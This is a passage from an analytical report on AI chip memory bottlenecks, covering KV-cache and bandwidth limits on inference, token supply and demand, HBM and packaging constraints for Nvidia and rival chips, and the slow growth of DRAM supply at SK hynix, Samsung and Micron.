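The other 70% of the bandwidth isn't necessarily recoverable, because the 30% figure also reflects the time chips spend exchanging results with one another, which the calculation doesn't model separately. Most of the runs used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figure for a full rack is an extrapolation. Still, some of the loss does look avoidable. Nvidia's B200 chip consists of two dies, and *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) finds that a cache kept entirely on one die's memory gets only half the advertised bandwidth. In September, Rani Borkar, who runs Microsoft's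 data centre hardware, made a similar point about shortages, saying that people treat memory as a supply problem but "in reality, it is a system problem" (Peddie, 2026, *Memory efficiency becomes AI’s constraint*).

Comparing two Nvidia racks gives more direct evidence that bandwidth matters. The GB300 can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 and has 54% more HBM, but it reads that memory no faster. When both racks ran a 744-billion-parameter model at 135 tokens a second per user in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, the GB300 produced only 17% more tokens per chip. At lower speeds per user, the batches would be larger and the extra arithmetic would probably help more.

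### Ways to use less memory

Designers can get more tokens from the same HBM by making the model or its cache smaller. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of an ordinary KV cache for one user:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. The heads are parts of the model that process the earlier text in different ways. Designers have found ways to reduce several of these factors.

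The simplest way to reduce memory traffic is to use fewer bytes per number. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 would take up 2 terabytes, and each read would take 3.5 milliseconds instead of 0.87. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* calculates that storing the cache in 2 bits per number gives a 1.25-fold gain with one user and a 4.82-fold gain with 32. The gain is smaller with one user because most of the memory traffic is then weights, which this method doesn't shrink. Also deleting the least useful parts of the cache brings the reduction in memory traffic to 6.6-fold, but the model may make more mistakes without part of its context.

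Kimi K2.6 also compresses the keys and values. Its method, multi-head latent attention, stores a short summary of them for each token, which the model uses to compute attention. *PackKV* (2025) reports that CodeLlama 7B, an older model without this compression, needs 50 gigabytes of cache for 100,000 tokens, more than three times the size of its weights. Kimi K2.6 has about 140 times as many weights but needs only 3.5 gigabytes for the same text, though part of the saving comes from lower precision. The method requires three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode, but the processors that do it would otherwise be waiting for data.

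In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. When the guesses are right, the rack gets several tokens from one read of the weights. According to Epoch AI, the best versions make decode about three times as fast but raise total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because they don't speed up prefill. Speculative decoding also stops helping once computing is the bottleneck, since checking several guesses takes more arithmetic than writing one token.

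A more radical option is to do without HBM, as Groq's chips do by keeping the model in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor itself. Caballo Compute's *InferBench* puts the bandwidth of one Groq chip at about 80 terabytes a second, ten times that of a GB200 chip. But each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so Kimi K2.6 would need more than 2,000 of them for its weights alone. Groq chips are therefore most attractive to customers who will pay a lot for speed. Nvidia now includes Groq hardware in its Vera Rubin platform and has started producing it, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*. Because SRAM takes up space on the processor die, using it in place of scarce HBM requires more processor wafers.

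Flash memory makes the opposite compromise, with plenty of capacity but less speed. *FlashAccel* (2026) proposes using a faster kind, high-bandwidth flash, to run language models. According to the paper, one H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, has room in memory for fewer than eight requests at a time when it runs Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Why inference capacity has grown faster than computing power

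Counting arithmetic alone misses much of the improvement in recent chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which rates chips on their arithmetic, their memory and the links between chips. On this index, a GB300 does about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast.

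Memory capacity can explain a large part of that gap. A server with eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of HBM, has 640 gigabytes in total. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 of those, which leaves room for about 31 users with 128,000 tokens of context, or four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for nearly 4,500 such users, or 62 per chip. Reading speed may limit the batch before memory is full, but the H100 server doesn't have room for a large batch even if it could read memory faster.

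The number of chips working closely together also matters. In Li's index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight. In a group of eight, each chip has to hold 62 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's weights and takes almost 8 milliseconds to read them at full speed. In a rack of 72, each chip holds 7 gigabytes and takes less than one millisecond.

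Li's figures come from a model of how chips perform, but the gap was even larger in a benchmark called AgentPerf. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Nvidia ran the tests and had an incentive to make its new product look good.

Some of this growth will be hard to repeat, because the industry can move from groups of eight chips to groups of 72 only once, and larger groups will probably bring smaller gains. The growth also helps inference more than training. Training on existing text is similar to prefill, because the model can process many tokens at once, so its speed depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. But developers also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts. Writing out those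 attempts is decode work, so more memory bandwidth speeds up this part of training too.

### Whether the world is running short of tokens

Epoch AI scaled its estimate up to all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000 of them. They made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If they all served Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second or more per user, they could produce the following:

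| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion |

The figure for the longest prompts is probably too low for agents, because it assumes the racks process all 128,000 tokens from scratch each time. A rough recalculation that assumes 95% of the text is already cached more than doubles the figure.

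Epoch AI expected this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. Total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year, but total computing power was growing 3.4-fold and would eventually limit supply. Epoch AI gauged demand by the number of tokens companies processed. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion a second, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion a second for all providers. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year.

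Those totals include prompts, so they are not directly comparable with the table. Google's 1.2 billion might include only about 130 million output tokens. Epoch AI therefore also estimated demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. These engineers, about 14 million in all, would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The racks could easily supply that whole range with short prompts, but could not supply the upper end with very long ones.

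Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was probably close, especially for agents, but it listed serious doubts. It didn't know how large the models producing these tokens were, or how much of the growth came from small, cheap ones. Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the leading models, so those models would produce fewer tokens on the same racks. Better software and smaller models could also meet today's needs with less hardware, though lower costs would attract new uses.

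Another problem with using processed tokens to measure demand is that a company can't process more tokens than it has capacity for. The number therefore can't grow tenfold a year for long if capacity grows only three- or fourfold. Smaller models, better software and previously idle chips must have made up the difference. In a shortage, token growth would slow even if people wanted many more tokens.

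Google's latest figures might be an early sign of this. Its API, through which other companies use its models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up 40% in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, API traffic would grow 3.8-fold in a year, close to the growth in supply and far below tenfold. But slower growth could equally come from weaker demand, and the API is only part of Google's traffic.

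Prices should help distinguish the two, because a shortage ought to raise the price of tokens from a given model. So far it hasn't. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected over 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year over 2025–26. For a given level of quality, prices fell by about half. But the cost of completing a task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason before they answer. Posted prices also don't reflect rationing, which is how Anthropic dealt with its shortage in the spring.

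The chips on order could turn a shortage into a surplus. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of HBM shipments to estimate how many chips companies could make between 2025 and 2027. Running today's best models day and night, those chips could do as many hours of work as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If only a fifth of that capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Either prices would have to fall a long way, or developers would have far more computing left over for research than they have now.

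## Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips: which part limits production

Li and Bye based their forecast of AI chip production on HBM shipments. This works only if HBM supply limits production, which has not always been true. In 2024 the main limit was advanced packaging, and within a few years it could be the supply of processor dies.

### Putting a chip together

TSMC makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. Around eight weeks later, it mounts them with the HBM stacks on a shared silicon base called an interposer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between processor and memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* reports that Nvidia's Rubin has two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print at once, and room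 for eight HBM stacks.

A chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many chips TSMC can finish:

finished chips = the smallest result of (supply of a part ÷ amount needed per chip)

Suppose there are enough processor dies for a million chips, enough packaging capacity for 900,000 and enough HBM for 700,000. TSMC can then finish only 700,000 chips, and the remaining dies go unused until more HBM arrives. Buying more dies would not increase output, and buying more HBM would increase it only up to the packaging limit of 900,000.

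The amount of HBM each chip needs matters as much as the supply. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes, and the later B300 carries 288, so the memory for a million H200s is enough for only about 490,000 B300s. But a B300 does roughly 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so those 490,000 chips can do as much of it as about 1.2 million H200s. A fixed supply of HBM therefore limits the number of chips more than it limits their total computing power.

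### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have produced, and multiplies those numbers by the cost of the parts in each chip. It also compares the parts they used with the world's supply. Companies publish few of these numbers, so Epoch AI works many of them out from revenue, inventories and analysts' reports. The table combines Epoch AI's cost estimates with Epoch AI's estimates of supply:

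| Part | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 | Share of world supply the four used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | over 90% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% | about 12% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | not estimated |

Packaging was the first bottleneck. TSMC could package 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024, but Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD still used nearly all of that capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. By the end of 2025, TSMC could package 65,000–75,000 wafers a month, and the four companies' share of capacity was down to 80–85%.

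HBM then became the tighter limit as Nvidia produced more B300s and Google produced more of its TPU v7, which has 192 gigabytes of HBM, six times as much as the v6. In the second half of 2025, the four designers used nearly all the HBM in the world. Nvidia's share had risen from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75%, so the other three were competing for the rest.

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, rising from roughly $12 billion to $32 billion, while spending on other components doubled from about $10 billion to $20 billion.

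A part can account for much of a chip's cost without limiting production. HBM already made up half of the cost in early 2024, months before packaging became the main obstacle. Its share then grew largely because each new chip used more of it. The estimate for late 2025 is uncertain, but HBM would still account for 54% of the cost even if every error had inflated its share.

The four designers' large share of supply is not conclusive evidence of a shortage either, because few other products use HBM or CoWoS and AI chips would take most of the supply even if there were plenty. Buyers' behaviour is better evidence. All three HBM makers had practically sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the lithography machines. They would have little reason to do that if they could order more memory.

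### HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin

Rubin uses a new generation of memory, HBM4. Each chip has 288 gigabytes, the same as the B300, but Nvidia lists it at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about 3.5 times as many. If HBM makers could produce HBM4 as easily as the previous generation, the same number of gigabytes would support far more computing power.

HBM4 has been harder to make and costs much more. Bernstein once expected the price to triple to $53 a gigabyte, according to a Wccftech headline. At that price, the memory for one Rubin would cost about $15,300, up from $5,100. If Bernstein's 36% cut in October started from $53, its new forecast is about $34 a gigabyte, or $9,800 per chip, which is still nearly twice the old cost for the same capacity. Hyperscalers pay much of this increase. Meta raised its 2026 capex range by $10 billion and cited component prices (*Memory has grown to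 nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, 2026).

The memory is also slower than Nvidia had planned. In early 2025 Nvidia reportedly wanted 13 terabytes a second per chip. It later raised the target to 22, but suppliers struggled to reach that speed, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. The final figure is 19.2. Nvidia described the earlier numbers as preliminary targets and pointed out that independent benchmarks had already used the final specifications (TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026)).

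For a full rack, the change lowers memory bandwidth from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes a second. Reading Kimi K2.6's weights once would take 0.36 milliseconds instead of 0.32, still far less than the 0.87 milliseconds on the older GB200 rack.

The cuts are larger for customers who buy Rubin chips in groups of eight. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that Nvidia cut the eight-chip system's bandwidth by 26%, from 176 to 130 terabytes a second, and its memory capacity from 2.3 to 2 terabytes. Nvidia may be saving the fastest memory for its large racks, or something else, such as cooling, may limit the smaller system.

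### Shorter stacks

Nvidia can also stretch its HBM supply by using shorter stacks. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply more HBM4 in stacks of eight DRAM dies. In a shortage, the main advantage of shorter stacks is that they use fewer dies, but they are also easier to cool and package.

A Rubin chip with eight stacks of 12 DRAM dies uses 96 dies of 3 gigabytes each, for a total of 288 gigabytes. If each stack had eight dies instead, the chip would use 64 dies and have 192 gigabytes, so the same number of dies could supply 50% more chips. Each chip could still read its memory just as fast, because the number of data lines in a stack doesn't depend on how many dies it has.

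However, each rack could serve fewer users with long prompts. A rack of 72 such chips would have 13.8 terabytes of HBM instead of 20.7. After loading Kimi K2.6, it would have room for about 3,000 users with 128,000 tokens of context, compared with nearly 4,500. With 50% more racks, the total number of users would be almost the same, and they would share 50% more arithmetic and bandwidth. But the extra racks would also need 50% more processor dies and packaging, so a shortage of those would partly replace the memory shortage.

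Nvidia is considering a much larger memory cut for Rubin Ultra, planned for the second half of 2027. It had promised up to a terabyte of HBM4E, the next generation of memory, on each chip. In August it was reportedly testing at least three versions, some with only 192 or 256 gigabytes (권, 2026, *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, in Korean, based on reporting by The Information). Nvidia worried that it would not get enough HBM4E and that stacks of 12 would have too many defects.

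A chip with a terabyte of memory would hold Kimi K2.6's weights twice over, but a developer using 192-gigabyte chips would need three just to load them. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, suggested that cloud providers and AI developers might have to reconsider how many chips they need for large models. Nvidia had not settled the final design in August, so some of these versions may never go on sale. By September it was reportedly moving towards eight-layer memory stacks for Rubin Ultra (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

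### How late Rubin is

In late November, the investment bank Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips from 2.02 million to 1.63 million. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) attributes the cut to too many defective HBM4 stacks, limited packaging capacity at TSMC, and the difficulty of cooling denser systems. Packaging was therefore a problem again, a year after it seemed to have eased.

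Nomura expects most of the missing equipment to arrive later. It lowered its 2026 forecast for Nvidia's 72-chip racks from 62,000 to 60,000, but raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 to 75,000. The two-year total rose from 128,000 to 135,000.

Other accounts disagree about the length of the delay. The Korean report *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) said that large shipments might slip to the first half of 2027, and mentioned both HBM supply and defects in the substrate, the board underneath the interposer. But Nvidia has started shipping Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

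These accounts may be compatible. At Morgan Stanley's price of $7.8 million a rack, $20 billion would pay for about 2,600 racks, or 185,000 chips. Delivering the rest of Nomura's 1.63 million chips in racks by the end of December would bring in over $150 billion, but Nvidia expects only $130 billion of revenue from all its products between November and January. So Nomura is probably counting chips at an earlier stage of production, and many of them won't be running in data centres until 2027.

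Nvidia tries to secure scarce parts by ordering them far in advance. Shilov reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion. Ordering this early gives suppliers a reason to expand, but it also makes it harder for smaller chip designers to get parts while supply is tight.

Nomura expects global spending on AI servers to rise by 143% in 2027, to about $886 billion, while the number of servers rises by only 54% (杨, 2026, *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*). The average server would then cost 58% more. Part of the increase would pay for better machines, and the rest would cover higher prices for memory, packaging and other parts.

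### Whether processor dies will be next

Epoch AI expects advanced processor capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. It was a milder one in 2024 and 2025 because the four AI chip designers used only about 11% of that capacity, while phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest. TSMC's factories were busy, but an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone company.

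AI chip designers can afford to pay TSMC more. Processor dies made up about 13% of an AI chip's component costs in late 2025, so if TSMC had doubled its price, those costs would have risen by only about 13%. Nvidia could easily have covered that from its profit on each chip. A phone maker with thinner margins would find a doubled price much harder to pay.

Outbidding other buyers becomes less effective as AI's share of supply grows. If supply is fixed, AI chip designers would have to take about an eighth of everyone else's wafers to double an 11% share, but two thirds to double a 40% share. They already use so much of the HBM and packaging supply that they have few other buyers to outbid.

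The next generation of chips also puts more pressure on the supply of 3-nanometre wafers. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 have moved to the 3-nanometre process, and TSMC has been making Nvidia's Rubin on it since early 2026, according to Wccftech. AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers could therefore grow much faster than its share of advanced wafers overall. Google's sales of TPU systems to other companies add to its need for wafers.

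TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production* reported that TSMC was increasing 3-nanometre production by 50% after Nvidia asked for more. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of advanced wafers for 2025's chips at 3.2–3.5 million, of which the four designers used about 400,000. If a third of the total was 3-nanometre, a 50% increase would add about 550,000 wafers a year, more than all the advanced wafers those designers used in 2025.

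This suggests that processor dies will become more expensive before they stop AI chip production from growing. Nomura listed memory and packaging among the reasons for the Rubin delay, but not a shortage of processor wafers. Epoch AI also expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. But if Nvidia uses shorter HBM stacks to make more chips, it will need more processor dies sooner.

### Huawei and the export controls

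Huawei has trouble getting HBM for a different reason. In December 2024, the United States restricted HBM sales to China, including sales by Samsung and SK hynix, whose factories depend on American technology.

Chinese companies stocked up before the rules took effect. Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024, worth about $1.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that buyers other than the four American designers bought about 38% of the world's HBM supply that quarter. This fits the reports of stockpiling, though quarterly estimates are rough.

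The price works out at only $200 a stack, which suggests the stacks were older, smaller types. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, used eight stacks with a total of 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a B300. Samsung's December shipments would have been enough for about 875,000 of these chips if Huawei had received every stack, but other Chinese companies were buying too.

Huawei's small share of AI chips in 2025 was due to a limited supply of processor dies as well as memory. Without TSMC, it has to get its dies from Chinese factories with older equipment. If Huawei had enough dies for a million chips but enough HBM for only 800,000, unlimited HBM would add just 200,000 chips before the dies ran out. Memory probably explained little of Huawei's shortfall while its HBM stockpile lasted, and explains more of it as the stockpile runs down.

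To replace imported HBM, Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. Huawei would not need to buy finished stacks abroad for these chips, but Chinese factories would still have to make the memory in large numbers without some of the equipment that Samsung and SK hynix use.

The controls also left more HBM for American companies. Epoch AI attributes the jump in the four designers' share in early 2025 partly to the collapse in Chinese demand. The benefit was probably smaller than the drop in sales to China, because Nvidia and Google needed newer types of HBM than Chinese companies had been buying.

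## SK hynix, Samsung and Micron: why memory supply grows slowly

SK hynix kept about 80% of its revenue as operating profit between July and September 2026, so it has a strong reason to make more memory. Yet it expects memory to stay scarce until 2030, according to Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026). Supply grows slowly partly because HBM uses a lot of silicon and new factories take years to build. Memory makers also have a commercial reason to expand slowly, because they lost billions of dollars the last time they had too much capacity.

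### Building an HBM stack

An HBM stack begins as DRAM wafers. The factory prints hundreds of memory dies on each wafer, etches thousands of tiny holes into every die and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power between the stacked dies.

A finished wafer is about three quarters of a millimetre thick, and the copper goes only a little way in, so the factory grinds down the back until the copper shows. This leaves a few hundredths of a millimetre of silicon, which bends and cracks easily.

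Machines then cut out the dies that have passed their tests and stack 8 or 12 of them, joining the copper contacts with tiny bumps of solder. Resin fills the gaps and helps to carry heat away. The base die, at the bottom of the stack, passes data between the memory and the AI chip. In HBM4 it is more like a processor than a memory chip. SK hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes its own. 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* that base dies helped to improve the results of Samsung's contract chipmaking business.

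Each die has some spare memory cells and vertical wires to replace faulty ones. But grinding and joining can damage a die that had passed its tests, and nobody can take a finished stack apart to replace one layer. A small risk at each layer therefore adds up:

| Chance that each layer works | Good stacks with 8 layers | Good stacks with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
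| 95% | 66% | 54% |

When one bad layer ruins a stack of 12, it also wastes 11 good dies. This is one reason Nvidia has been asking for stacks of eight. The makers don't publish their success rates, but SK hynix told investors in October that HBM4 had done better than planned and that the company had raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, a Korean account of the call.

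### How much silicon HBM uses

In March 2024, Micron told investors that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, to produce the same number of bits. It expected the ratio to be higher for HBM4, the next generation.

Micron had said earlier that an HBM3E die was about twice as large as a DDR5 die with the same capacity, because the vertical wires and extra data lines need room. Failed stacks can account for most of the rest of the difference. If 69% of stacks work, as in the 97% row of the table, each usable gigabyte of HBM3E takes about 2.9 times as much silicon as a gigabyte of DDR5 (2 ÷ 0.69, ignoring losses in ordinary production).

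Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers and makes ordinary DRAM on all of them. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte, moving 10 wafers to HBM yields only as many gigabytes as 3.3 wafers did before. Total output falls by 6.7%, although the factories still process 100 wafers. If HBM needs four times as many, output falls by 7.5%.

*AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, cites reported agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for OpenAI's data centres, which it puts at about 40% of world output. That implies world output of about 2.25 million wafers a month. Moving a tenth of those wafers to HBM would reduce memory output by as much as closing factories that process 150,000 wafers a month, and new plants would have to make up that loss before total supply could grow.

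Because of this ratio, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue from a wafer. In Bernstein's October figures, it costs only about twice as much per gigabyte as the ordinary DRAM in the same Nvidia rack. The comparison is rough because that rack uses low-power DRAM instead of DDR5, but it suggests that a wafer of HBM now brings in less money than a wafer of ordinary memory.

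Makers therefore have a reason to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM unless HBM prices rise, which they are doing. SK hynix has agreed 2027 prices and volumes with its main HBM customers and expects the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Micron also expects the gap to narrow (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*).

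### Smaller cells and new clean rooms

For decades, chipmakers got more memory out of the same factory by shrinking the cells. A DRAM cell holds one bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a smaller capacitor is less able to hold enough charge to read reliably. Each new generation now takes more steps to make and adds less capacity. Micron told analysts in June that supply was growing slowly because of these smaller gains, the large number of wafers HBM uses and the need for new sites.

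A more compact cell layout could increase memory supply. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is roughly the width of the finest lines on the chip. Today's cells take up 6F², and SK hynix is developing a 4F² version that would fit up to 50% more cells into the same area at the same line width. The company is also working on DRAM with cells in several layers, but neither design is ready to relieve the present shortage.

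Memory makers can also increase output by processing more wafers, but that takes more clean-room space, where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits. CSIS estimates that a new memory factory costs $15–20 billion. Once the building is finished, the maker has to install hundreds of machines, including lithography machines from ASML, and adjust the process until most dies work. Each wafer then spends months in production.

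Customers also test new memory before they buy it in large quantities, a step called qualification that can take longer than expected. Samsung developed a 12-layer HBM3E stack in early 2024 but reportedly did not get Nvidia's approval until September 2025.

Micron's first new plant in Idaho shows how little a shortage can speed things up. The company broke ground in September 2022. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027. A year of record prices later, it expects them in the middle of 2027, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Here are the main DRAM projects:

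| Plant | Maker | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | SK hynix | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| First plant at Yongin, South Korea | SK hynix | Production grows during 2027 |
| ID1, Idaho | Micron | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | Operation in 2028 |
| Expansion in Japan | Micron | First output in the second half of 2028 |
| ID2, Idaho | Micron | First wafers in late 2028 |
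| First plant in New York | Micron | First wafers in 2030 |

SK hynix said in early 2026 that it aimed to open the first Yongin clean room in February 2027, three months ahead of schedule. Samsung gave the date for P5 in November 2025, when it decided to start construction.

In 2022, Micron planned 600,000 square feet of clean room in Idaho, about ten American football fields, and SK hynix intends to build four plants at Yongin. But floor area is a poor guide to output, which also depends on how quickly the company installs machines and on what it makes. Micron expects industry-wide DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028. At 22% a year, shipments would be about 49% higher in 2028 than in 2026.

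### The slump of 2023

New plants are late partly because makers stopped investing a few years ago. The memory business has always swung between shortage and glut. When prices are high, every maker builds, and the new plants open at about the same time a few years later. Most of a plant's cost is sunk by then, so its owner usually keeps producing as long as the price covers materials, power and wages, and prices collapse.

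Past gluts drove the German maker Qimonda into bankruptcy in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, which is largely why only three big makers remain. Gluts still sharply reduce the survivors' profits. SK hynix's operating profit, for example, fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019.

The next boom came with the pandemic, when people bought many laptops and phones. They then had little reason to replace them, and by late 2022 memory was piling up in warehouses. Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won in 2023. Its memory business was still losing money in the third quarter, when the whole company's operating profit was 2.43 trillion won (TechPowerUp, 2023). Samsung's quarterly profit was 44 times as high three years later.

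All three makers responded by cutting production. Micron reduced the number of wafers it started by nearly 30%, and Samsung, which had held out longest, announced cuts in April 2023. They could reverse these cuts within months. SK hynix also cut its 2023 investment by more than half, which had a longer effect because a clean room begun in 2023 could have been producing memory by 2026. Demand for HBM began to rise quickly just when the makers were least able to pay for new capacity.

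### Record profits

The latest results look very different. This table converts Korean won at about 1,336 to the dollar:

| | SK hynix | Samsung's chip division | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | July–September | July–September | June–August |
| Revenue | $78 billion | $110 billion | $54 billion |
| Operating profit | $62 billion | $80 billion | $44 billion |
| Operating margin | 80% | 72% | 81% |

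Samsung's chip division also makes processors for other companies, but its memory revenue alone was about $105 billion for the quarter, more than five times the figure a year earlier. Adding SK hynix's and Micron's revenue brings the quarterly total to roughly $238 billion. CSIS puts worldwide memory sales in all of 2024 at $165 billion.

Most of the memory makers' revenue growth comes from higher prices. Evertiq reports that Micron's DRAM revenue rose 27% from one quarter to the next, while the company shipped only about 5% more bits. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much more memory AI developers have been getting.

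SK hynix may also have lost its lead in HBM. Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter. A stronger Samsung gives Nvidia another large source of HBM4, but the wafers used to make it can't be used for other memory.

### Five-year contracts

Buyers have responded to the shortage by signing unusually long contracts. SK hynix has agreements with 14 large customers that cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). The agreements usually run for five years, and some customers want longer ones.

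SK hynix has also said that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) reports the same of Samsung. But SK hynix is counting demand it is still negotiating as well as signed contracts, according to 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*. The company intends to keep roughly half of its capacity outside long-term contracts so it can respond to market changes. Much of its "sold out" capacity could therefore become available again if AI orders fell.

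The contracts let prices move with the market within an agreed range, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Suppose the range is $6–12 a gigabyte. If the market price falls to $4, the customer still pays $6, and if it rises to $15, the customer pays $12. The real limits are secret, but a low floor would give SK hynix little protection in a glut.

By June, Micron had signed 16 agreements with customers ranging from four hyperscalers to small car-parts suppliers. Fortune (2026) describes them as take-or-pay contracts with binding volumes for 2026 to 2030. They were worth $100 billion (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). By the autumn Micron had 26 agreements, which it expects to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. It has also agreed to sell most of its 2027 HBM.

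Customers have backed Micron's agreements with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Micron expects $61.5 billion of revenue this quarter. At that rate, the 35% of revenue covered by the agreements would be $86 billion a year, so the commitments equal about four and a half months of purchases under the agreements.

A customer facing a slump might rather lose its deposit than pay for years of memory it can't use. Micron could sue for the rest, but it would be suing a company it hoped to sell to later. Buyers should still be more likely to honour these contracts than the looser agreements of earlier cycles, which they often renegotiated when prices fell. The contracts also give makers more confidence to add capacity, and give hyperscalers a claim on memory that smaller buyers can't match.

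### Forecasts of a long shortage

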